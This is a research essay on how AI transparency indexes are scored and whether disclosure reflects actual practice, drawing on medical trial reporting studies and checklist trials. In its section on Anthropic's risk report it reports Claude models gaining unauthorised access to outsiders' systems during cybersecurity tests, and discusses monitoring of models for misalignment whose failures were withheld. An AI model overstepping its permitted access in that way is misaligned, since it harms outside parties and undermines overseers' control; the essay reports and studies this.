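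Differences in weighting do not explain the gap between Grok 3's scores on the Atlas and the FMTI. If the Atlas's eight sections counted equally, Grok 3 would still score 75.5%. Applying the Atlas's weights to the FMTI's marks, by matching each Atlas section with the nearest FMTI subdomain, lowers xAI's score. This is because the Atlas gives 45% of its weight to risk and safety evaluation, where Grok 3 earned nothing on the FMTI.

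Differences in scope do not explain it either. The FMTI covers many topics that the Atlas leaves out, such as who uses a model and how the company monitors it after release. But 48 of the FMTI's items roughly overlap with the Atlas, covering data, computing power, model information, risks, safeguards and permitted uses, and Grok 3 earned four of those 48.

| What is scored | xAI's score |
|---|---|
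| FMTI as published, Grok 3 | 14% |
| FMTI, only topics that both schemes cover | about 8% |
| FMTI marks with the Atlas's section weights | about 7% |
| Atlas as published, Grok 3 | 75.5% |
| Atlas with equal section weights, Grok 3 | 75.5% |
| Atlas as published, Grok 4 | 93.5% |

Almost the entire gap therefore comes from measurement, because the two projects assessed the same model on the same topics and reached opposite conclusions. For example, the Atlas's section on training data has three items worth 7, 6 and 2 points. Grok 3 scored 60%, or 9 points out of 15, which is possible only if it got full marks for describing its training dataset. On the FMTI, it got none of the 17 points for how the company acquired its data and what the data contained.

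Both marks might be defensible. According to its website, the Atlas awards an item in full if the information is present, so a sentence saying that the model learned from public web pages could be enough. The FMTI has items on the five largest sources of each kind, the size of the dataset and its mix of languages. The Atlas also gives points for information no developer would hide, such as the developer's name and the model's release date.

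The scores on risk are harder to reconcile. Grok 3 has 100% for critical risks on the Atlas, meaning the software found information on all five subjects, including child safety, but it has zero out of five on the FMTI's risk items. The FMTI requires a company to publish its risk evaluation at the time of release, so a document that came out months later would count only on the Atlas. The software may also have credited Grok 3 with a document about a later Grok model, an error that Xu and colleagues found in their own scoring of other developers. A reader could settle this quickly by checking the sources behind the Atlas's five entries.

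The published figures cannot yet show how much of the gap comes from easier items and how much from raters' mistakes. A buyer should not average the two scores and conclude that xAI is about half transparent.

### Agreement with the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on how responsibly they handle AI risks. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts read a file of evidence on each company and grade the company in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The 37 indicators cover conduct as well as disclosure, so a company can lose marks for working with the military or weakening a promise to pause development, even if it does so openly.

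Eight of the nine companies are also in the 2025 FMTI. The Safety Index scores below use the American grade scale, where a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0.

| Company | FMTI 2025 | FMTI rank | Safety Index 2026 | Safety Index rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 |
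| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 |

With d as the difference between a company's two ranks and n as the number of companies, the rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1) = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.79

With eight companies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.96. Leaving out DeepSeek raises the measured correlation to 0.93. Most of the correlation comes from both schemes placing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the top. Among the other five companies, it is 0.2. The comparison omits the FMTI's top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, because the institute does not grade them.

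DeepSeek moves the most because it publishes a lot about its model and little about safety. It earned three of the FMTI's four points for model information and four of nine for computing power, but one of five for risks and none for monitoring after release.

If both schemes measured openness, they should agree better where their subjects are closest, but there is no sign that they do. Grades in the Safety Index's information sharing domain, which has ten indicators, have a rank correlation of 0.75 with the FMTI, slightly lower than the correlation for the overall Safety Index score. The overall Safety Index has a correlation of 0.68 with the FMTI's ten items on risks and safeguards. With so few companies, these differences mean little.

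Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that a sustainability rating agency that thought well of a company overall tended to rate it higher in every category. This may also happen in the Safety Index, where the same seven experts grade all six domains. A good impression of Anthropic's research, for example, could raise its grade for information sharing. Outsiders cannot test for this because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential and lets each reviewer decide how much weight to give the evidence.

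The two indexes also cover different periods, since the FMTI scores models current in spring 2025 and the Safety Index uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. xAI fell from fourth to seventh place between the institute's last two editions, so a few months can alter the ranking as much as a change of method.

### Has transparency fallen?

The mean FMTI score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The index's team announced the 2025 result under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). The article acknowledges that the criteria had changed, and the paper lists several other things that changed at the same time.

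Scores rose in 2024 on an unchanged list of 100 items, but companies could now submit reports to the team. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items each, so much of the increase was real disclosure, though they may have disclosed it only because the team asked. In 2025 the team changed some of its standards and revised the list, keeping only nine items unchanged, adapting 36 and adding 55.

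The companies changed as well. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5, which pulled the mean down. Looking only at companies scored in both years gives a different picture:

| Companies compared | Earlier mean | 2025 mean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored, 2024 and 2025 | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| Nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 | about 55 | 49 | −5 to −6 |
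| Six companies scored in every edition, 2023 and 2025 | 36 | 43 | +7 |

About two thirds of the fall since 2024 disappears when the comparison is limited to the same companies. The rest is the net result of large changes in both directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. Amazon's two-point drop is smaller than the expected difference between two raters, even before allowing for 55 new questions.

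Participation also complicates the comparison. All nine of these companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the FMTI team compiled the reports for Anthropic and Mistral. Stanford CRFM notes that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Some of that gap reflects how open the companies already were. Wan and colleagues checked six items that depend on publicly visible material, such as released code or terms of use, for which it should matter little who writes the report. Companies that wrote their own reports still did better on these items, earning 4.6 of the six points against 3.5, but the gap was narrower. Mistral would probably have lost fewer than 37 points if it had taken part, because it would have supplied some of the missing information.

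Specific withdrawals of information are better evidence of a decline than the mean score, because readers can confirm them without accepting the FMTI's list of items or its view of what transparency is. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. AI21 Labs reported that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, then stopped giving a figure. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated systems enforce its usage policies, with penalties up to a ban, but its card for o3 has far less on the subject. Stanford HAI adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late with its documents for Gemini 2.5.

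Each case still has to be examined individually. Mistral lost the point for open weights because its flagship changed from Mistral 7B, which anyone can download, to Medium 3, which nobody outside the company can. This reflects a change in what Mistral sells, and it is publicly known that Medium 3 is closed. Meta used to state that it had trained on 16,000 A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and 7.38 million hours of chip time, but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial loss. But Meta also gave the chip's peak power as 700 watts, so readers can calculate that training used up to about 5.2 million kilowatt-hours, excluding cooling and other overheads, which they could not do from the number of chips alone.

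The team chose these examples as illustrations, so they show that companies withdrew some information but not how often. The nine unchanged items and the nine companies scored in both years give 81 answers that the team could compare directly. Publishing how many changed from yes to no, and how many from no to yes, would give a small measure of the trend, unaffected by changes in the items or companies. To link the full totals, the team could rescore some of the 2024 reports with the 2025 list. Statistical offices do something similar when they revise an inflation index, pricing both the old and the new basket for the same year.

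## Comparisons with underlying records: does better reporting mean better work?

Testing whether a high disclosure score goes with careful work requires comparing the document with a fuller record of the work. Medical researchers can often do this because a trial normally starts from a protocol, a written plan that reviewers approve before any patient enrolls. They have found that poorly reported trials were often conducted soundly, but also that poorly reported trials tend to give inflated results.

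### What cancer trials left out

In *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials*, Soares, Daniels and colleagues (2004) examined all 56 late-stage trials that the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a publicly funded network of cancer researchers in the United States and Canada, had finished and published since 1968. They looked for safeguards in the 58 resulting articles and the protocols, and the group's statistical office then verified what the trial teams had done.

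One safeguard was allocation concealment, which keeps the doctor who enrolls patients from knowing which treatment the next one will get. Without it, a doctor might steer sicker patients away from a new drug. Another was intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they stopped the treatment or switched.

| Safeguard | Found in the article | Actually done |
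|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 24 of 58 | 58 of 58 |
| Intention-to-treat analysis | 40 | 48 |
| Calculation of how many patients were needed | 9 | 44 |
| Expected difference between treatments stated | 7 | 44 |
| Accepted risk of a false positive set in advance | 6 | 44 |
| Accepted risk of missing a real effect set in advance | 6 | 43 |
| Dropouts described | 53 | 53 |

On a checklist with one point for each row, the articles would average 36% and the trials themselves 82%. Most of the missing information was in the protocols. For example, checking them raised the number of sample size calculations found from 9 to 40, and the statistical office knew of four more.

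The allocation concealment result is the most awkward for anyone who scores reports, because every trial concealed its allocation but 34 articles didn't mention it. A rater who marked those articles down would have been measuring differences in reporting rather than in how the trials were conducted.

Soares and colleagues warn that their sample may not represent other trials. The group also checked its own record, and two of the seven authors worked in its statistical unit. Handoll (2004) pointed out in a published reply, *Quality of trial methods is not good in all disciplines*, that an established and motivated group is likely to design and run its trials well. Soares and colleagues cite an earlier study of 63 breast cancer trials that compared articles with information from the investigators and concluded that faulty reporting did reflect faulty methods.

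The same research team later extended the comparison to eight cancer networks in *Published methodological quality of randomized controlled trials* (Mhaskar, Djulbegovic and colleagues, 2012). They compared articles with protocols for 429 trials and again found that mostly good methods were poorly reported. Larger trials reported blinding and intention-to-treat analysis better, but their actual methods were no better than those of smaller trials, so someone relying on the articles would have wrongly judged the larger trials to be more careful.

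In *Impact of reported vs. actual methodological quality assessment on treatment effect size*, Mhaskar, Magazin and colleagues assessed "actual quality" from either the protocol or the article, so a team that planned a safeguard and then neglected it would still get credit for it.

### Asking the people who ran the trials

Researchers without access to protocols can ask the authors. Devereaux and colleagues (2004), in *An observational study found that authors of randomized controlled trials frequently use concealment*, read 105 trial reports and received answers from authors about 98 of them. The last column covers only trials whose articles did not mention the safeguard.

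| Safeguard | Articles that did not mention it | Authors who then said they had used it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 55% | 96% |
| Blinding of patients | 26% | 20% |
| Blinding of health care providers | 64% | 65% |
| Blinding of data collectors | 84% | 65% |
| Blinding of people judging outcomes | 83% | 79% |
| Blinding of data analysts | 96% | 50% |

Whether an unreported step had actually been done depended heavily on the item. When an article did not mention allocation concealment, the authors nearly always said they had used it. When it did not mention blinding the patients, they usually had not blinded them, perhaps because a team that makes dummy pills is unlikely to forget to write about them. Both omissions lower a total score by the same amount.

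Authors asked whether they took a recommended precaution have a reason to say yes, so the 96% may be too high. Protocols give a much lower figure. *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols* (Pildal and colleagues, 2005) checked the protocols of 96 trials whose articles left concealment unclear. The protocol described adequate concealment for 15 trials (16%), was unclear for 80, and described an inadequate method for one. Under looser criteria, 33 of 83 unclear trials (40%) had adequate concealment.

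The 16% may be lower than the true share of teams that concealed allocation, because protocols also omit details. A team could have used sealed envelopes without mentioning them in either the protocol or the article. The two studies leave a very wide range for how often a trial with an unclear article had concealed its allocation.

Articles can also overstate what a team did. *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* drew on interviews with authors and found that only about 7% of self-described randomised trials had assigned patients by an accepted random method. *CONSORT 2010*, the explanatory paper for that year's guideline, cites a review of 119 reports that claimed an intention-to-treat analysis. A rater relying on the claims alone would have given all 119 the point, but in 15 of them the researchers had excluded some patients or had not analysed everyone as assigned.

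### Do higher reporting scores go with better methods?

Most of these studies compare single safeguards. Huwiler-Müntener and colleagues used a total score, which makes their study the closest medical parallel to a disclosure score. In *Quality of reporting of randomized trials as a measure of methodologic quality* (2002), they rated 60 reports of placebo-controlled trials on a 25-item scale based on CONSORT, then compared the low- and high-scoring reports on three methods.

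| | 23 low-scoring reports | 18 high-scoring reports |
|---|---|---|
| Median reporting score | 9 | 18 |
| Adequate allocation concealment | at most 1 (4%) | 8 (44%) |
| Adequate blinding | 16 (70%) | 16 (89%) |
| Intention-to-treat analysis | 9 (39%) | 13 (72%) |

The high scorers look better on every row, partly because the researchers judged both reporting and methods from the same articles. An article that did not describe concealment lost marks for reporting and could not get credit for the method either. In the low-scoring group, concealment was unclear in all but one report.

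A second comparison largely avoids this problem. The 33 trials with an intention-to-treat analysis had a median reporting score of 15.0, and the 14 that analysed patients by the treatment they actually received had a median of 14.5. The other 13 trials presumably did not explain their analysis well enough to classify. Among trials that did explain it, the reporting score was almost no help in identifying those that used the better method, intention-to-treat. Even among high-scoring trials, more than half did not show adequate concealment.

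### The evidence that omissions matter

In *Empirical Evidence of Bias* (1995), Kenneth Schulz and colleagues compared the results of 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses (studies that pool trials of the same treatment) on pregnancy and childbirth. Compared with trials that reported adequate concealment, trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated the treatment's benefit by 41% on average, as measured by the odds ratio, and trials with unclear concealment exaggerated it by 30%. For example, if well-concealed trials correctly found that a treatment had no effect, trials with unclear concealment would typically have found that it cut the odds of a bad outcome by 30%.

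Moher, Pham and colleagues (1998), in *Does quality of reports of randomised trials affect estimates of intervention efficacy*, found a similar figure for inadequate concealment, 37%. Treatments also appeared more effective in trials with low total quality scores, cutting the odds of a bad outcome by 52%, compared with 29% in high-scoring trials. Jüni and colleagues found no such association in their heparin trials, so a total score can indicate bias in one set of trials and not in another.

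Larger collections of trials give smaller estimates of the bias from poor allocation concealment. In 2012, Savović and colleagues pooled data on 1,973 trials and found that inadequate or unclear concealment exaggerated benefits by about 7%. *Adequacy and reporting of allocation concealment*, a smaller review of trials in four general medical journals, found that trials with inadequate concealment had 1.8 times the odds of a significant result. It presents this as confirmation of the earlier work, but the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.7, so the difference could be due to chance.

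### How both findings can hold

An omission is informative only if some of the teams that leave a safeguard out of their reports also left it out of their work. Let p be the share of teams that use a safeguard and r the share of those teams that report it. If nobody claims it falsely, the chance that a team used an unreported safeguard is:

P(used | not reported) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

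In the radiation group, every team concealed allocation (p = 1), including those whose articles didn't mention it. Suppose that in another field only half the teams conceal allocation, and that 41% of those report it, the same rate as in the radiation articles. A team that doesn't report concealment then has a 37% chance of having used it, down from 50%. A reader who assumed that these teams had not concealed allocation would be wrong more than a third of the time.

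Schulz and colleagues' figures suggest that pregnancy and childbirth trials were more like the second field. If their unclear trials were simply a mixture of well-concealed and badly concealed ones, about two thirds would have to be badly concealed to produce a 30% exaggeration (on the logarithmic scale used for odds ratios, ln 0.70 / ln 0.59 is about 0.68). This estimate is rough, since teams that write poor reports may have other weaknesses too.

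Mhaskar and colleagues' analysis of treatment effects fits this explanation. In the cancer trials, poorly reported concealment was associated with a 6% larger effect on survival, but actual quality was not associated with the size of the effect. The researchers concluded that judging bias from reports can mislead. However, their result is weak evidence that concealment does not matter, because nearly every trial used it, leaving too few without it for comparison. Their finding on blinding is hard to interpret because they describe the ratios for both concealment (0.94) and blinding (1.24) as exaggeration, though ratios on opposite sides of 1 should indicate differences in opposite directions.

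Readers of AI documentation would need to know p for each item, and nobody has measured it. They cannot use the figure from cancer research, because the groups there followed a common approval process and a public funder reviewed their plans.

### Checking Anthropic's risk report against fuller records

Outsiders seldom see enough of an AI developer's records to make this kind of comparison. One recent exception concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, which assesses how likely the company's models are to cause a catastrophe. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, sets out eight claims and lists limitations. The section also has an appendix on how Anthropic monitors models used inside the company and how it tested that monitoring. The report would almost certainly earn the point for a checklist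 item on whether the developer describes its monitoring.

Three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

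The fuller record made the work in the radiation trials look better than the articles did, but here it made one part of the work look worse. Trial authors may leave out a safeguard because it seems routine, whereas a company has commercial and security reasons to withhold examples of its monitoring failing. Withholding them may be sensible if they would help someone evade the monitoring, but it still gives the public too favourable a picture.

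The comparison is limited because the fuller record was another document by the same company, and the review relied on that document alone. Jurkovic and colleagues did not inspect the monitoring logs, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

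METR had much more access for a second review, in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models the company had in mid-July. But the two differed on whether those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which METR thought plausible.

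Readers could not fully retrace METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) accompanied the second review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the redacted material was not important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The importance of redactions therefore varies between documents, and a rater who sees only the public text cannot estimate it.

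Sometimes the company's own knowledge is incomplete. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some others that also involved internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident in them. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The company would have earned the same point in July as in September on a checklist item asking whether a developer reports incidents.

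These cases show that a document can satisfy a checklist while the fuller record supports a different judgement on something important, but not how often this happens. Each case involves a company that agreed to be examined, and the records of companies that have not agreed could be better or worse.

### Does a disclosure score predict anything?

No published study appears to have tested whether AI developers with higher disclosure scores later have fewer incidents or do better on external tests or audits. The closest evidence is the correlation between the FMTI and the AI Safety Index, but the experts who grade companies for the AI Safety Index rely partly on the same company disclosures.

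Incident counts would be a poor outcome to predict. A company that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes what it finds will have more recorded incidents than one that doesn't search, so openness could appear to cause incidents. Popular models also have more opportunities to fail, so a study would have to adjust for usage.

Measurement error adds another difficulty. Charles Spearman, a psychologist, showed in 1904 that it weakens correlations in a predictable way:

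r_observed = r_true × √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_true is the correlation between the two properties without measurement error, r_xx is the reliability of the score and r_yy is the reliability of the outcome. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not error. If a score has a reliability of 0.5, its expected correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome is at most √0.5, or about 0.71.

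The right value of r_xx depends on what counts as error. Two FMTI raters' totals for a company typically differ by about three points, while the 2025 totals range from 14 to 95. If rater disagreement were the only error, reliability would be about 0.99, and the error would hardly weaken a correlation across all 13 companies.

A study of later incidents would need the score to reflect something lasting about a company, and that is much less certain. Across the nine companies that the FMTI scored in both 2024 and 2025, the two years' totals have a correlation of only about 0.5. Some of the movement was real change and some came from the new list, so this is not strictly a reliability, but it is a reasonable value to try. Suppose the true correlation with safety is 0.6 and the safety test has a reliability of 0.7:

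r_observed = 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.35

With 13 companies, a study would have about a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant correlation of that size. It would need around 60 companies for an 80% chance, and there are not 60 frontier developers. Failing to find a correlation among 13 companies would therefore be very weak evidence that disclosure and safety are unrelated.

### A study that could work with few developers

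Scoring several releases from each company helps less than it seems to, because documents from one company resemble each other. If n companies each contribute m documents and the correlation between documents from the same company is ρ, the effective sample size is:

n_eff = nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Four releases from each of 13 companies give 52 documents. If ρ is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 21 independent documents, far short of 60.

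Comparing each company with itself over time would be more informative. Researchers could score each system card on the day of release, publicly register a prediction, and have outsiders run the same tests on every model. They could then check whether a company's models become harder to jailbreak once it starts reporting the results of jailbreak tests. This would control for stable differences between companies, such as size, but not for changes that happen at the same time. For example, a new safety team that improved both the testing and the writing could still produce a misleading association.

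Auditors could also repeat the medical studies using individual checklist items instead of whole companies. For each of ten developers, they might randomly draw 20 items reported in the public documents and 20 that were not, then look up all 400 in internal records without knowing the company's total score. For the reported items, they would check whether the records support the statement. For the unreported ones, they would check whether the developer had done the work anyway, as Devereaux and colleagues did by asking authors.

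With 200 items of each kind, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from one company tend to be alike. The results would estimate p for the kinds of work on the list, and how often developers claim work they did not do. The auditors would need permission in advance to publish these percentages even if the records stay secret. They should also name the developers that refuse to take part, since a sample of volunteers could make the whole industry's documents look more trustworthy than they are.

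## Controlled trials: does requiring a checklist improve reports?

Requiring authors to fill in a checklist is an easy way to try to get more complete documents. Medical journals handle enough manuscripts to test this in controlled trials. They randomly select which authors must fill in the checklist, and raters who don't know which authors were selected score the finished articles. There are only a dozen or so frontier AI developers, too few to run the same trial on system cards, so most of the evidence comes from medicine.

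### A required checklist at PLOS ONE

The largest test is IICARus, a trial that Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) ran with the journal PLOS ONE and reported in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*. It used ARRIVE, a reporting guideline for experiments on live animals. Between March and June 2015, a computer assigned 845 manuscripts to the checklist and 844 to the journal's usual handling. Authors in the checklist group got an email saying that their manuscript could not advance until they had completed an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page where they had covered each item. The journal followed up with authors who didn't reply, then let their manuscripts advance anyway. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial.

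PLOS ONE accepted 332 manuscripts from the checklist group and 340 from the other. The main measure was the share of these articles that complied with all 38 parts of ARRIVE, which was zero in both groups.

A different result for full compliance was very unlikely. The researchers had planned for a rise from 1% to 10%. If the 38 parts were independent, reaching 10% would require about 94% of articles to comply with each part (0.94^38 ≈ 0.1). The median article complied with 39.5% of the relevant parts in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other group.

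Reporting improved by a statistically significant amount on only one part of the checklist. In the checklist group, 74% of articles described how the animals were kept, such as their food, lighting and temperature, compared with 52% in the other group. Laboratories already have these facts, and authors can add them in a sentence, but that can't fully explain the improvement, because details of the animals' housing, which look just as easy to supply, appeared in fewer than 3% of articles in either group.

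The checklist probably had a small effect. Compliance was higher in the checklist group on 29 of the 38 parts, lower on six and the same on three. The average difference was about 2.4 percentage points, and husbandry alone accounts for a quarter of it. Hair and colleagues also compared reporting of four safeguards against bias, but did not formally test the differences. With the checklist, 42% of articles stated whether the researchers had assigned animals to groups at random, compared with 29% without it. In both groups, 19% stated whether the researchers had assessed results blind.

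Two trained raters scored each article on 108 questions, and a third settled their disagreements. On 72% of the articles, the first two gave the same answer to at least 80% of the questions. Kappa ranged from 0.90, for whether the title names the species, to −0.03, for whether the article specifies the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test. Rating errors make an improvement look smaller, but they are unlikely to hide a large one. If raters wrongly credit a share f of the missing items and overlook a share m of the reported ones, a true difference d appears as:

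d_observed = d(1 − f − m)

With both error rates at 10%, a 10-point improvement would still show up as 8 points.

### Why authors change so little

A small pilot study at another journal, BMJ Open, suggests an explanation. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, report that 20 authors completed a checklist while submitting their manuscripts and only five then added anything to their methods sections. Those five went from reporting 63% of the items to 74%. If the other 15 changed nothing, the average gain was:

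share of authors who revise × their gain = 0.25 × 11 ≈ 3 points

This finding is close to the IICARus result, but it is weak evidence because it comes from 20 manuscripts with no comparison group. It suggests that a checklist can help authors who act on it, but that most authors fill it in without changing the manuscript.

In *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016) built a website that combined CONSORT with its extensions for particular kinds of trial to produce a checklist for each author's study. Authors at 46 journals used it while revising their manuscripts. Those in the comparison group could only make CONSORT's diagram of how patients moved through the trial. Articles in the WebCONSORT group reported 51% of the items assessed, against 47% in the comparison group. The confidence interval for the difference runs from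 a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 10, which excludes the 15-point gain the trial was designed to detect.

The trial also showed how easily people make mistakes before anyone fills in the form. The researchers had to drop 127 of the 324 manuscripts, mostly because they weren't reports of randomised trials, although the journals' staff had been told to select only those. Cobo and González (2016), in *Taking advantage of unexpected WebCONSORT results*, thought this finding deserved further research. Among the remaining authors, more than a fifth chose a wrong CONSORT extension or missed one they needed.

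A checklist may come too late if the article is already written. Struthers and colleagues therefore gave authors a template containing the reporting items before they had finished writing. They recruited 130 authors but received only 37 usable manuscripts. Authors with the template fully reported 57% of the items and the others 50%. The interval for the difference ran from −5 to 18 points, so the template may have helped a good deal or not at all. An earlier writing tool did better when Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015) tested it on students in *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial*. Students who used it to write six sections of an article from a published protocol produced more complete reports. But they worked in an organised writing session, and an author with a real study may not give the tool the same attention.

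### When somebody checks the text

Peer reviewers already read manuscripts, so a journal could ask them to look for missing items. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested this in two trials, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. They emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often leave out, with a short description of each, and asked them to request whatever was missing. The emails made no clear difference to the completeness of 243 published trial reports or 178 published protocols. As possible reasons, they suggest that reviewers are unpaid and busy, and may know no more about reporting guidelines than authors do. Reviewers may also have asked for the information without getting it.

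In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), a doctoral student on the research team who knew CONSORT well checked the manuscripts. He used each author's checklist to find the relevant passages, judged whether they actually covered eight core items, and wrote specific requests, which the authors received with the ordinary reviews. For example, he might ask them to state who did not know which treatment a patient was getting, instead of just calling the trial "double-blind".

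All 24 manuscripts in this trial, 12 of them in the comparison group, came with a completed CONSORT checklist, but on average they adequately reported only 4.6 of the eight items. After revision, the manuscripts the student had checked averaged 7.0 items and the others 5.7. Among the manuscripts the journal did not reject, eight of the nine checked ones improved, compared with three of the nine others.

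The next table shows the trials side by side. Each trial used its own list, so the levels can't be compared between rows, but the differences within each row give a rough idea of what each approach achieved.

| Trial | What the researchers added | Articles | With it | Without it | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | Checklist at submission | 672 | 39.5% | 36.8% | 2.7 (not reported) |
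| Hopewell and colleagues | Tailored checklist at revision | 197 | 51% | 47% | 4 (−2 to 10) |
| Struthers and colleagues | Template for writing | 37 | 57% | 50% | 7 (−5 to 18) |
| Speich and colleagues, trial reports | Reminder to reviewers | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Speich and colleagues, protocols | Reminder to reviewers | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Blanco and colleagues | Expert check and specific requests | 24 | 88% | 71% | 18 (4 to 32) |

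(The first row compares medians and the others compare means. The last difference allows for how complete the manuscripts were at the start.)

The pattern suggests that a form changes little unless somebody reads the text and writes back about what is missing. But the best evidence that such feedback helps is a trial of 24 manuscripts, and its interval is wide. The journal rejected six of the manuscripts before they could be revised, so the researchers had to estimate their final scores. Under the least favourable assumptions about those six, the benefit disappears. The raters also scored the same eight items that the student had written about, so the result does not show whether the rest of the article became clearer.

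Earlier trials at the Spanish journal Medicina Clínica suggest the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) tested adding a statistician to the review, suggesting checklists to the ordinary reviewers, and doing both. Suggesting checklists had no positive effect. In 2011 the same team tested an additional review that looked for reporting-guideline items missing from the manuscripts. *Effect of using report guidelines during peer review on final manuscript quality* (2011), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), calls the improvement moderate, while Blanco and colleagues call it slight and Speich and colleagues call it strong. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled 152 manuscripts from the two trials and found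 no clear effect (a difference of 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.61).

Checking also takes time. The doctoral student spent an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. At that rate, PLOS ONE would have needed about four full-time staff to check eight items in each of the about 5,000 animal studies it was publishing a year at the time of IICARus.

### Why comparisons between journals look better

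Observational studies are more encouraging than the trials. In 2012 Turner and colleagues reviewed them for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. According to *Better Reporting of Scientific Studies*, an editorial in PLOS Medicine, they found that articles reported trials more completely in journals that endorsed CONSORT. A later review of nine other guidelines, by Stevens and colleagues, was inconclusive, according to *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals*.

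Journals choose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that do may also have more staff or attract larger and better-funded trials. In Speich and colleagues' study, articles reported more items if the trial was large or the journal had a high impact factor, whether or not the reviewers had received a reminder. In a comparison between journals, such differences could easily be mistaken for an effect of endorsement.

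Comparing one journal's articles before and after it adopts a checklist avoids that problem but introduces another, because reporting may be improving everywhere. Suppose articles in a journal report 50% of items before the change and 60% after it, while articles in similar journals without a checklist go from 50% to 58%. The before-and-after comparison shows a gain of 10 points, but subtracting the change elsewhere leaves 2:

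effect = (60 − 50) − (58 − 50) = 2 points

This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the journals would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

Some of the better observational results may still be real. Hair and colleagues contrast their trial with studies of the Nature journals, where the quality of reporting improved more than in comparison journals after the publisher began requiring a checklist. But editors at the Nature journals were heavily involved in applying the policy, so these results fit the idea that checking matters and are little evidence about the effect of a checklist that nobody reads.

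Trials can also understate a guideline's effect, because the comparison groups had usually been exposed to it already. PLOS ONE's instructions encouraged all authors to follow ARRIVE, and every journal in the WebCONSORT trial endorsed CONSORT. Those trials measured the effect of adding a checklist to an endorsement, which may be smaller than the combined effect of both.

### A checklist assistant at NeurIPS

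NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist of 15 questions about matters such as limitations, code and computing resources, with a short justification for each answer. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) offered authors a GPT-4 assistant that compared their answers with their paper and suggested improvements. Authors volunteered 234 submissions. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the assistant made papers better.

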